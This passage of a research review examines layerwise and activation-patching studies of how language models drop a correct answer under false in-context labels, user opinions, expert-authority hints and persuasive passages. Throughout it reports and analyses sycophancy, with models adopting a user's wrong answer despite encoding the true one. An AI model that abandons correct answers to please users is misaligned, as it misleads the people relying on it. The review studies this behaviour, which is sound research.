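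Results for 15 SST-2 prompt formats suggest that the middle layers may cause that rise by registering associations between words before the model has identified the task. A review that praises a film makes the word "good" more likely whatever the task is. Accuracy rose and then fell in ten formats, all of which used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels, but not in the four that used "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", or numbers of stars. The remaining format gave poor results even with correct examples.

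A model could also work out the ordinary answer first and then apply the rule it has learned. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied this with sums whose answers are always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. After 16 such examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the answer that was one too high, such as 7 for 3+3, on 86% of the test sums. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six late attention heads with those from a run with ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

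The same six heads mattered when the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer to the next letter (A to B, and so on), a setup very close to permuted labels. Replacing these heads' outputs restored many of the original answers, but some shifted answers remained.

These results support the idea that a late step turns an ordinary answer into the one that fits the examples. However, Ye and colleagues did not use a lens to check whether the model favoured 6 over 7 at an earlier layer. Even if it did, switching to 7 would not be a mistake, because 7 is the intended answer to the prompt. Whether a late override counts as an error depends on the purpose of the examples, which the layerwise curve cannot show.

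### The tuned lens and late losses under correct labels

The late fall in accuracy also appears with the tuned lens, which corrects for differences in format between layers. Belrose and colleagues, who include Halawi and Steinhardt, tested BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They show results for SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "True", "False" or "Not sure". Under false examples, accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to 33%, the same as guessing, by the final layer.

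The peak was therefore 7 to 12 points above chance, similar to the average for GPT-J. The tuned lens tends to hide an early lead for an answer that later loses, so a peak that appears anyway is less likely to come only from the logit lens's format problem. The SICK labels also show that the effect does not require words like "good" and "bad". But Belrose and colleagues used the same calibrated accuracy, so their curves also do not show how often the true answer led.

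Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find that models can lose accuracy in their late layers even when all the examples in the prompt are correct. They report that stopping at the critical layer helped on most datasets in every model. They mention a net benefit from removing late layers in GPT2-XL, but their averages show a small loss, from 54.2% to 53.7%.

GPT-J's late layers lowered accuracy by 10.3 points under permuted labels but raised it by 1.5 points under correct ones, so a general tendency to lose accuracy late cannot explain the main result in that model. GPT-NeoX's late layers lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under permuted labels and 0.5 under correct ones, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors. These averages are little evidence that false labels caused a late loss in GPT-NeoX, although stopping at layer 27 instead beat the full network on 14 of the 16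 tasks.

Late layers can also reduce confidence in an answer without replacing it. In the family stories that Curth and colleagues used, the logit lens gave family relations a very high combined probability about two-thirds of the way through the network. In almost all the models, this combined probability dipped in the final layers, which spread probability over more tokens. If the late layers only flatten the distribution, the log-odds between two answers shrink towards zero but do not change sign.

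### Results on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that attention heads in the later layers carry labels from the examples into the answer. They give weaker support to the claim that the model favoured the true answer before those layers. The largest models in the 2026 studies have 8 billion parameters.

The closest replication is Liu's study, in which all eight examples carry the same label. Final accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, compared with 51% to 86% under balanced labels. Logit-lens predictions from the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B were almost 100% correct at layers 9 to 11 and 0% correct by layer 14, which looks like a clear late override.

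But accuracy was also close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 under balanced labels, then fell to 49%, about chance. The score covers only descriptions of dogs, so a lens biased towards "dog" over "cat" in those layers would produce both peaks whatever the description. Using the same lens in both conditions controls for bias in the difference between the curves, as Liu argues, but doesn't show whether "dog" was really ahead in either one. A curve for descriptions of cats, with every label reversed, would help settle this.

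Liu's patching results do not depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, copying attention outputs from three layers of a balanced run restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog". In Llama, copying them from five layers, including 7, 9 and 10, restored 89%. So the misleading examples were already affecting the computation before or while the lens showed the true answer ahead.

Liu also replaced the labels with varied nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that false induction heads cannot explain this, because there is no single wrong label to copy. The result shows that models can copy from the labels in a prompt without a consistent link between class and label, but class-sensitive heads could still matter when there is such a link, as in the original experiment.

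If a model can learn the true answer only from the examples in the prompt, its early layers should not favour that answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on such tasks, in which they had to work out an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. One false example among as many as eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. When the false example caused Qwen3-4B to answer the arithmetic task wrongly, the answer followed the false rule 81% of the time.

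Under the logit lens, the true and false rules both had almost no probability until the late layers, where they rose together. In one of the first layers where the rise appeared, the true rule's average probability was 0.026 and the false rule's was 0.025. Masking a small number of attention heads improved performance by more than 10%, so heads can spread a false rule even when the true rule had no earlier lead. Some individual questions could still have had an early lead, but the averages fit the view that such a lead depends on what the model knew before reading the examples.

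Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated that prior knowledge from the influence of the examples. They gave models twelve examples with ordinary labels such as "animal" and "food", and then exchanged the two words throughout. In both versions, they measured the log-odds of the label that the examples supported. Half the sum of the two values gives the pull of the examples, and half the difference gives the pull of the words' ordinary meanings. Under exchanged labels, the two pulls oppose each other, so the log-odds of the true answer are the pull of meaning minus the pull of the examples:

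| Qwen3 model | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Log-odds of the true answer under exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.10 | +0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | −0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | −0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | −1.05 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows more. This fits a 2023 finding by Jerry Wei and colleagues that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt reversed labels but smaller ones could not, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts.

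Gao and Gao also give a reason why false labels take effect late. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36 first record the class of each example at the position of its label. About ninety heads, mainly in layers 21 to 29, then find the examples whose class matches the new item and copy their labels. These heads resemble false induction heads, but there are many more of them than the five that Halawi and colleagues removed. Gao and Gao replaced head outputs with averages rather than zeros, which avoids the main problem with the earlier ablation.

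Gao and Gao found other heads that suppress the influence of word meaning, so some heads do work against the true answer. The combined effect of these heads grew from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. But Gao and Gao did not trace which answer the model favoured at each layer, and they concluded that word meaning enters through the late layers. If so, the true and false answers compete in the same part of the network, and the model may not have favoured the true one first.

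## Layerwise curves under a user's wrong opinion

When a user states a wrong opinion, most published layerwise curves look like pre-emption. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most evidence, neither answer leads until about halfway through the network, when the user's answer takes the lead. One study of medical questions gives some evidence of a late override, because probes could decode the true answer from earlier layers before an expert's wrong opinion displaced it. The clearest reversals from true to false happen over the sentences of a written reply, rather than over the layers of one forward pass.

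### The Decision Score

Wang and colleagues had the user endorse one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, before each question. They counted how often a model agreed with the user, how often it was right, and how often it chose one of the other two wrong options. If a model ignored the user, it should choose the endorsed option about half as often as the other two combined. When the user claimed to be a beginner, Llama-3.1-8B chose the endorsed option 49% of the time and the other two 10% of the time.

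To see where this happens, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama and to Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, they converted the logits of the four answer letters into a Decision Score:

Decision Score of option x = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. Logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and so do logits of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. On a single question, the true answer scores higher than the false one exactly when the log-odds are positive, but the score does not show how large the lead is, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one in an average over questions. An option with no systematic advantage averages about 0.5.

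In the first ten layers of Llama, the average scores were similar with and without the opinion, and neither the true answer nor the endorsed one was clearly ahead. The curves separated at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, as the true answer rose without the opinion and the endorsed answer rose with it. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19 in Llama and layer 22 in Qwen. They conclude that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging, which makes this a case of pre-emption.

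The curves are averages, so the true answer could still have led on a minority of questions. They also appear to include questions that the model gets wrong even without a user's opinion, which would lower the true answer's average score in both conditions. Chen and colleagues avoided this second problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. In the same Llama model, each option's share of the total probability on the four answer letters stayed near 25% until layer 16, and then the endorsed answer's share rose sharply. This is better evidence for pre-emption, though the shares are still averages.

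Wang and colleagues also describe a second stage, in which the opinion changes the model's internal representation more deeply. They measured the KL divergence between the lens's output distributions with and without the opinion. In Llama, the divergence stayed negligible through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only after the Decision Scores had separated. The paper places the peak divergence at around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32, the last, in another, so it is unclear how many layers after the separation the peak occurs.

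The delay may reflect how the divergence is measured rather than a separate stage. If the distributions cover the whole vocabulary, as the description suggests, the divergence depends on how much probability the answer letters have. Suppose the true and endorsed letters share 1% of the probability, and the opinion changes the split from 0.9% and 0.1% to 0.1% and 0.9%. The divergence is then only 0.025 bits, but the same reversal gives 2.5 bits if the two letters share all the probability. A preference that reverses at layer 19 could therefore produce a large divergence only several layers later, once the letters hold most of the probability.

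### Hints from medical experts

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, by Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, makes a stronger case for a late override. They used multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. After the options, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought the answer was, for example, B. The suggested option was always wrong, and it was the same for all four people.

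On questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Gemma changed 291 answers to the hinted option when the hint came from the resident, 117 when it came from the third-year student and 68 when it came from the first-year student.

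Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to locate the peak layer, where the hinted answer takes a lasting lead over the true one. Under the physician's hint, it was layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen. Layer 17 is near the middle of Llama, although they describe all three layers as late. Chen and colleagues found that Llama begins to favour any answer letter at that same layer, which leaves little room for the true answer to lead earlier.

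In Gemma, the curves under all four hints stayed close to the neutral ones until the peak layer, and Joswin and colleagues infer that authority had no measurable effect before then. But the difference in probability can be small even when the difference in log-odds is large. If the true answer has a probability of 0.001 and the hinted one 0.02, the log-odds are already about −3, yet the probabilities differ by only 0.019, well below the 0.05 required for a peak layer.

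Their probes provide more direct evidence that the true answer came first. They trained the probes on neutral runs to predict the correct letter, then applied them to hinted runs in which the model had changed its answer. In Gemma, probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the peak layer, compared with 25% for guessing. So before that layer, the last position's vector seems to have represented the true letter even in runs that ended on the false one. Pre-emption alone would not predict this result, but it does not fully establish a late override, because a probe does not show which letter the output step would have favoured.

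Joswin and colleagues interpret the fall as the model's knowledge being erased. An accuracy of 5% shows that the probes had begun to read a different letter, presumably the hinted one, but the true answer could still be present in a form that probes trained on neutral runs do not detect. A new probe trained on hinted runs could test this. One of their examples suggests that the knowledge survived. When asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly concluded that the urine would have low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

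The position of the hint may help explain why these results look more like an override than Wang and colleagues' results do. Attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so an opinion that comes first can affect how the model processes every word of the question. If the hint comes last, the model has already processed the question and options without it, which gives the true answer a better chance of reaching the last position. Neither group tried both orders.

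### Why authority mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other

Wang and colleagues also found that a user's stated expertise made almost no difference to agreement. They added introductions in which users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in a subject, and report that agreement varied by at most 4.4% within any model, although their detailed results show a range of about 7 percentage points for Pythia. They conclude that models do not represent a user's expertise internally.

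However, they also tested introductions in the third person, such as "An expert in abstract algebra" in place of "As an expert in abstract algebra", and here the results are different. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong opinion:

| Model | First person, beginner → advanced | Third person, beginner → advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% → 45.8% | 23.9% → 35.3% |
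| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% → 39.5% | 23.5% → 34.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% → 61.9% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% → 77.8% | 51.4% → 60.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% → 88.1% | 77.0% → 70.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% → 64.3% | 43.1% → 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% → 58.5% | 45.8% → 47.9% |

When the opinion was attributed to a third person, all four instruction-tuned models agreed more with experts than with beginners, by 6 to 11 points. The other three models showed no consistent pattern. Since the level of expertise changed the instruction-tuned models' answers, they must represent it, at least when the opinion belongs to a third party. Joswin and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and third-person hints, so part of the disagreement disappears when the conditions are similar.

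The physician's hint had a far greater effect than 11 points, so the remaining gap is still large. Joswin and colleagues suggest that "board-certified physician" is a recognised social role, whereas the introductions used by Wang and colleagues only described competence. They also argue that those introductions paired users with unrelated subjects, but this is uncertain because Wang and colleagues say they inserted "the MMLU subject", which could mean the subject of the question. Joswin and colleagues also calculated their percentages using only questions that the model had answered correctly, while Wang and colleagues used all questions.

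Other experiments support an effect of authority. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, followed endorsements in proportion to the endorser's expertise in every domain tested. When the endorsed answer was correct, a first-year medical student's endorsement barely changed accuracy, while a physician's raised it by up to 38 points. Two of these researchers also worked on the layerwise study, so the support is not fully independent.

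In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared the effects of attributing the same wrong answer to a "verified source" and to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The verified source changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models the user had a smaller effect. Neither affected Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Kumar and Chopra also found a direction in the residual stream for each kind of influence and removed the directions one at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 points and with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 11 points and with the wrong user by 42. Models can therefore process a reported authority somewhat differently from a user's own claim to expertise, which would help explain how both earlier results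 could be right.

The preference for authority also varies by model. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a user's tentative opinion with a suggestion from "a Stanford professor". On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly, it adopted the user's wrong answer 38% of the time and the professor's 84%. Llama-3.1-8B adopted each about 51% of the time, although it was the model most affected by the physician's hint.

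### A difference between two groups of questions

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey argues that sycophantic models detect the user's error but agree anyway. The main evidence concerns attention heads, but Pandey also measured layerwise curves in three models. The user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", so the log-odds compare a token for disagreeing, which is the true reply when the user is wrong, with one for agreeing.

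Pandey then divided the wrong opinions into those the model rejected and those it accepted, and calculated at each layer

difference = mean log-odds when the model disagreed − mean log-odds when it agreed

| Model | Largest difference | Layer | Final difference | Excess of peak over final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
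| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the fall after the peak in Gemma and Mistral as a late override. But the two means come from separate groups of questions, and their difference does not show whether the true reply ever led in the sycophantic group. Two hypothetical cases, with values close to Gemma's, give the same difference:

| Case | Mean when it disagreed, layer 19 → final | Mean when it agreed, layer 19 → final | Difference |
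|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers weaken both preferences | +12 → +5 | −8 → −4 | 20 → 9 |
| Later layers override the true reply | +23 → +5 | +3 → −4 | 20 → 9 |

Growth of the residual stream could by itself shrink both preferences, as in the first case. Publishing the two means separately would show which case applies.

Pandey tested the difference between the two groups by shuffling their labels 1,000 times. The real difference exceeded the shuffled ones at 56% of the layers in Gemma, 76% in Mistral and 31% in Llama. This shows that the groups differ at those layers, but it does not test whether the fall after the peak reflects an override.

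Mistral's difference also peaks very late and halves over the last two layers, where other models often spread their probability more widely. In Llama-3.1-70B the difference grows until the end, and Pandey suggests that a distinct override disappears as models get larger. But the three models come from three different families, so the contrast may not be due to size. A steady rise also doesn't rule out overrides. If the mean log-odds of the true reply went from +2 to +0.96 when the model disagreed with the user and from +1 to −0.9 when it agreed, the difference would rise from 1 to 1.86 even though the true reply had lost its lead in the cases where the model agreed.

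### Before the model starts to reason

Written reasoning adds a second sequence along which an answer can gain or lose its lead. Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and used them both before the reasoning began and at points along it. At each layer they calculated

ΔL = logit(answer given without the opinion) − logit(sycophantic answer)

ΔL equals the log-odds of the true answer only if the model was right without the opinion. If it was wrong, a positive ΔL means the model favours one false answer over another. Some of the questions, such as moral dilemmas, have no correct answer.

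Without an opinion, ΔL in Qwen stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose steeply. With an opinion, the final layer already favoured the sycophantic answer before the model had written anything. An instruction to think step by step moved ΔL back towards the original answer even before the model had done any reasoning. The curves show no clear preference in the early layers, which is what pre-emption would predict, but a tuned lens could hide an early lead for an answer that later loses.

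Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy in the final answers. On questions the models had answered correctly, it lowered agreement with the user from 51% to 25% in Llama, from 38% to 8% in Qwen and from 22% to 14% in Gemma. But it raised agreement from 8% to 17% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Losing the answer during written reasoning

To see how the preference changed, Feng and colleagues divided each piece of written reasoning into ten equal parts. At the end of each part, they added the words that introduce the final answer and calculated ΔL for the next token. They sorted the questions by whether the model was sycophantic only without reasoning, only with it, in both cases or in neither. When only the reasoned answer was sycophantic, ΔL at first indicated a preference for the original answer, then moved towards the user's. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, ΔL moved in the opposite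 direction.

The sorting largely determines the direction of these changes, since a model that starts on one answer and ends on another must switch at some point. The curves also show when the changes happen. On average, the changes were gradual, which suggests that agreement can develop during the reasoning, but averaging could also have smoothed out sudden jumps. The reasoning text sometimes changes direction abruptly. On questions with correct answers, the most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning was an argument that supported another option, or none, followed by a conclusion that favoured the user's option.

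In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the individual sentences that cause such changes. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. A wrong suggestion on its own rarely changed the models' answers, so the researchers put it at the end of a longer conversation in which the user described personal worries or experiences.

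They kept questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. A model guessing among four options would pass only about 2% of the time, so the test mostly excludes questions the model can only guess at. But a question the model gets right 60% of the time can also pass, and the model would often get that question wrong without any pressure from the user.

For each sentence, the researchers generated 20 continuations from the text before it and 20 from the text including it. They define the sentence's importance as

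importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points (an importance of at least 0.5). In one example, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and wrongly suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model's log-odds for the true answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, were +5.4 after four sentences. They fell to −2.4 after the fifth, which mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer.

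The lead clearly switched from the true answer to the false one, but the switch happened between sentences, and this is one example chosen as an illustration. The fifth sentence also did not fix the outcome, since the sixth raised the log-odds by 2.4, back to about zero, before the model eventually gave the user's answer. Duszenko and colleagues describe anchors as sentences that commit a model to agreement, but this commitment is weaker than in the rat experiments, where later evidence had no effect.

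Their totals also suggest repeated reversals. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations. At least one anchor occurred in 87% of the 101 sycophantic conversations and 13% of the 408 correct ones. Conversations with any anchors therefore averaged about ten. Accuracy cannot fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers in between, so either the model's preference reversed many times or the labelling was less strict than the definition.

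Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up gradually during the reasoning. Their probes identified upcoming anchors with 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor itself, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy at the end of the prompt was at least 63% in three of the four models, so the prompt had already made some difference. The anchors also tended to occur early, 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, which leaves little time for a gradual build-up.

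Some of what the probes detected could be detected from the words alone. With a lower threshold for anchors, a classifier that used only word frequencies was 77% accurate on the Llama model, compared with 92% for the probe. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the two were about equally accurate, and on Falcon-H1R-7B the word-based classifier was better, at 76% compared with the probe's 67%.

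## Causal tests of where the true answer is lost

When a user states a wrong opinion, information about it seems to reach the last position of the prompt before the model retrieves any answer, and then steers the model towards the wrong option. This fits pre-emption better than late override. The evidence comes from changing a model's internal vectors and measuring the effect on its answer. When a user only asks "Are you sure?", some attention heads instead appear to suppress the correct answer that the model has already given.

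### What patching adds to a layerwise curve

Activation patching can detect effects of an opinion that the logit lens misses. After copying the last position's vector from a neutral run into the same layer of a misled run, a researcher calculates how much of the true answer's lead returns:

recovery = (patched log-odds − misled log-odds) / (neutral log-odds − misled log-odds)

Suppose the log-odds of the true answer are +4 in the neutral run and −3 in the misled one. If patching at layer 14 raises the misled run's log-odds to +0.5, the recovery is 3.5/7, or 0.5.

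The patch leaves the opinion in place earlier in the prompt, where later attention heads can still read it. Patching at layer 14 would therefore do little if the override depended on heads that bring in the opinion after layer 22, but it would restore the true answer if the opinion had already arrived by layer 14 and later heads did not bring it in again. The curve is still necessary because an opinion could arrive early but take effect only after the true answer had taken the lead.

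### Patching at the last layer

Wang and colleagues patched activations in both directions between neutral runs and runs that included the user's opinion, at the layer where the two runs' output distributions differed most (layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5 7B). In Llama, copying the neutral run's vector into the opinion run reduced agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement in the neutral run to 47%. They conclude that representations in late layers cause sycophancy.

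But Llama has only 32 layers, so this patch replaces the finished result of the computation, and the model should give the other run's answer. The numbers are consistent with that. If agreement in the opinion run also started at about 47% and fell by 36 percentage points, it ended at about 11%. A model that ignored the user, answered two-thirds of the questions correctly and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options would agree equally often. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about where the two runs began to differ. Patching at layer 19, where Wang and colleagues place the turning point in Llama's preference, would have been more informative.

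### When the opinion arrives and when the answer does

Chen and colleagues patched each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in turn. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects, leaving out subjects that mostly need calculation. They kept a question only if the model passed their strict knowledge test, which included six changes to the options, and if at least one wrong opinion from the user then made it prefer the user's answer to the correct one.

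If several of the three wrong opinions swayed the model, the researchers used the one that favoured the wrong answer most. At least one opinion swayed Llama on 32.8% of the questions that passed the test of knowledge. The Llama results therefore describe only these questions, not the roughly two-thirds on which it resisted all three opinions.

In addition to the neutral run and the opinion run, there was a label-swapped run, which contained no opinion but exchanged the letters of two answers. In the question about the atmosphere, nitrogen would become B and oxygen A. The model's answer then changes from A to B, as it does when a user endorses B, but this time B is correct. Patching from the neutral run into the label-swapped run shows when the last position has received the letter of the answer. Patching from the neutral run into the opinion run shows when the last position has received anything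 that leads to the user's letter.

In Llama, recovery in the label-swapped run stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17 (Chen and colleagues number the layers from 0). In the opinion run, recovery began to rise at around layer 12. So for about five layers before the model retrieved any answer, the last position already contained information that would produce the wrong one. Retrieval began at layer 18 in Mistral and layer 28 in Gemma.

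The Gemma result also weakens the best evidence for late override under a user's opinion. In the experiment with physicians' hints, probes could decode the true letter from Gemma-2-9B's last position before layer 28. In the same model, Chen and colleagues found that copying the neutral vector into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before that layer. If the vector already contained the letter, the model was apparently not using it. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, so their results do not directly conflict, but it is now less certain that the model favoured the true answer when the probes could decode it.

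### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of one attention head at a time. In Llama's layers from 17 onwards, mostly the same heads mattered in the opinion run and the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of effects. These answer retrieval heads seem to fetch the model's answer whether or not anyone has stated an opinion. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only in the opinion run.

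Probes support the distinction. In the opinion run, the opinion heads' output strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. The retrieval heads' output encoded the correct answer in the neutral run and the user's answer in the opinion run. If the retrieval heads had first retrieved the correct answer and later components had replaced it, we would expect their output to encode the correct answer in both runs.

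The table shows the effects of intervening on the opinion heads. Patching replaced the heads' outputs with those from the neutral run, and ablation set one head's output to zero. The researchers chose questions for which, before any intervention, agreement with the user was 100% in the opinion run and accuracy was 100% in the neutral run.

| Model | First layer of answer retrieval | Agreement after patching opinion heads | Largest gain in accuracy under the opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss of neutral accuracy from ablating one head |
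|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

In Llama, ablating a few of these heads together removed most of the sycophancy and left neutral accuracy almost unchanged. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in the other two models.

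The ablation gains need to be compared with the gains from ablating random heads, because the way the questions were chosen makes accuracy in the opinion run start at zero, so any disturbance can only raise it. The patching results are less open to this objection because patching is more selective.

### A pointer to the user's answer

An opinion head could write the user's answer itself into the residual stream, or a reference that only later layers turn into an answer. To find out which, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and pasted it into an unrelated one, where only an answer should keep its meaning. A retrieval head's output made the wrong answer from the first question considerably more likely in the second, but the effect was only about a fifth as large for an opinion head. Opinion heads therefore seem to write mostly a reference to the user's preferred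 option.

The heads also do more than copy an answer letter. On TriviaQA, whose answers are free text, the researchers had the user endorse the model's own next-best answer and measured the log-odds between the first tokens of the two answers. Eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as on the multiple-choice questions. Eight of ten also matched when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and when the user gave an opinion only after the model had answered.

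Most of these heads already exist before a model is trained to act as an assistant. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base version, which has not had this training. The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both, at 0.118 and 0.117 on the recovery scale. The ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116 in the assistant and 0.051 in the base model. So the later training seems to have amplified the opinion signal and left retrieval almost unchanged.

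The user's opinion acts before the model has retrieved anything, like a starting-point bias in an accumulation model. Unlike such a bias, it doesn't produce a head start in the log-odds, which stay close to zero until retrieval begins and then move towards the user's answer from the first layer where they shift. In a late reversal, they would first move towards the truth. The patching curves summarise many questions, so they do not rule out a late override on a minority of them.

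### Persuasive passages

The same kind of redirection occurs when the prompt contains an argument instead of a bare opinion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a passage supporting a wrong option before the answer choices and tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads in the middle layers. In the Llama model, the most important head was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins.

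This head copies whichever option it attends to. Sun and colleagues showed this by restoring its attention weights from the neutral run while keeping the information at each position from the persuaded run. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.10 percentage points on average, compared with 47.28 points when they restored the head's whole output. Its attention weights therefore account for about 89% of the head's contribution to the error.

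Before layer 17, the last position's vector showed little sign of any option in the three dimensions the researchers examined. Afterwards, the vectors formed four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeded, the vector was in the correct option's cluster in the run without the passage and in the wrong option's cluster in the run with it. Sun and colleagues describe this difference as a sharp jump, but within the persuaded run, the head writes the wrong option to begin with.

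The persuasive passage and the user's opinion may redirect the heads' attention in different ways. In the persuasion experiment, earlier heads attend to key words in the passage and change the vectors at the positions of the answer options, which makes the wrong option attract more attention. When Sun and colleagues held the later heads' attention fixed, changes to these earlier layers had much less effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues instead found the opinion in the vector at the last position, which determines what the retrieval heads attend to. The order of the prompt could explain part of the difference, because a passage before the options can alter the vectors at their positions, but an opinion after them cannot.

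### One matrix or many heads

Two papers by Valentin Noël place the cause of sycophancy in an MLP rather than in attention heads. *Belief Without Justification* tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, weakening the dominant directions of a single MLP weight matrix (those in which it stretches vectors most) reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening these directions raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* adds that aggressive weakening also affected the models' other abilities.

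These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that patching MLPs had much less effect than patching a few heads, but the interventions differ. Patching changes only what differs between two prompts, while editing a matrix changes what the MLP does at every position on every prompt. The edit shows that changing this matrix can control sycophancy, but the opinion may enter the computation elsewhere. For example, the edit could change how strongly the model responds to an opinion that attention heads have already delivered. To use the result as evidence about late override, we would also need to know whether the matrix comes before or after the layers that retrieve the answer.

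Mistral-7B was the exception among Noël's models. Its tendency to comply was distributed, and editing one layer failed. Chen and colleagues also found a more distributed opinion signal in Mistral than in Llama, but they found the same in Gemma.

### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can make a model abandon a correct answer without suggesting another one, for example by asking "Are you sure?" *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) traced such reversals in Llama 2 models to a sparse set of attention heads, using path patching, which changes one component's influence along chosen routes through the network.

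Chen and colleagues compared this kind of doubt with a stated opinion. In both cases the user objected after the model had answered correctly, but only the stated opinion named another option. In Llama, the effects of individual early heads under doubt correlated at 0.27 with their effects under the original opinion prompt, and only four of the ten strongest heads were the same. The heads involved in Mistral also differed largely between the two prompts. Gemma almost never changed its answer in response to simple doubt, which left only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse.

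Some of the heads that mattered only when the user expressed doubt strongly encoded the correct answer in the second round. Replacing their output with their output from before the objection helped restore that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. This is closer to an override than anything they found when the user stated an opinion, because the model encodes the correct answer and then suppresses it.

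However, the model had already written this answer in the conversation, so the heads could have taken it from the text without any new evaluation of whether it is true. Conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong could test this. If the same heads also encode and suppress that wrong answer, they respond to the model's earlier answer rather than to the truth.

The suppression in the second reply also comes early, in heads that precede the layers where Llama retrieves an answer. A layerwise curve for that reply might therefore never show the correct answer in the lead, in which case the reversal would exist only between the two replies.

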